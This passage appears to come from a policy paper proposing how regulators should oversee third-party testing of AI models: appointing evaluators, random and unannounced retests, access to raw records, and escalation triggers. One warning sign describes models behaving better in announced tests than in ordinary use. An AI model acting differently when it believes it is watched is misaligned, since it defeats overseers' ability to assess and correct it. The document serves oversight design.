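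2. **Who appoints the other testers.** The regulator should choose them from an accredited pool and set the questions and the fee, and the provider should pay, much as in a skilled person review. This would change the present position under the Code of Practice, where providers choose their own external evaluators. *Warning sign:* the same evaluator returns to the same provider year after year, and the state's retests find faults that it missed.

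3. **How many models to retest.** Every model should have some chance of a retest, and riskier models a higher one. With 20 new models a year, the authority could retest the two most dangerous and draw two more at random from the other 18, giving each of those an 11 per cent chance. Some tests should be unannounced and resemble ordinary use. *Warning sign:* models behave noticeably better in announced tests than in unannounced ones, or providers can guess which models the authority will pick.

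4. **Who sees the raw results.** The regulator should receive the complete records and the unredacted report, and the public should get the conclusions and a description of anything removed. The regulator also needs enough people to read the records. After the Hugging Face break-in, the outside investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment" than human researchers, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes. *Warning sign:* the regulator's decisions repeat the auditor's summary, or most redactions concern the evidence on which the conclusions depend.

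5. **What triggers escalation.** The law should list the events that oblige the regulator to act, such as a refusal of access, a serious incident, or a retest that contradicts the private audit. For each, it should set a deadline for opening a state evaluation or publishing the reasons for not doing so. An evaluator should be able to report directly to the regulator without the provider's consent. *Warning sign:* a listed event occurs and the deadline passes without a test or an explanation.
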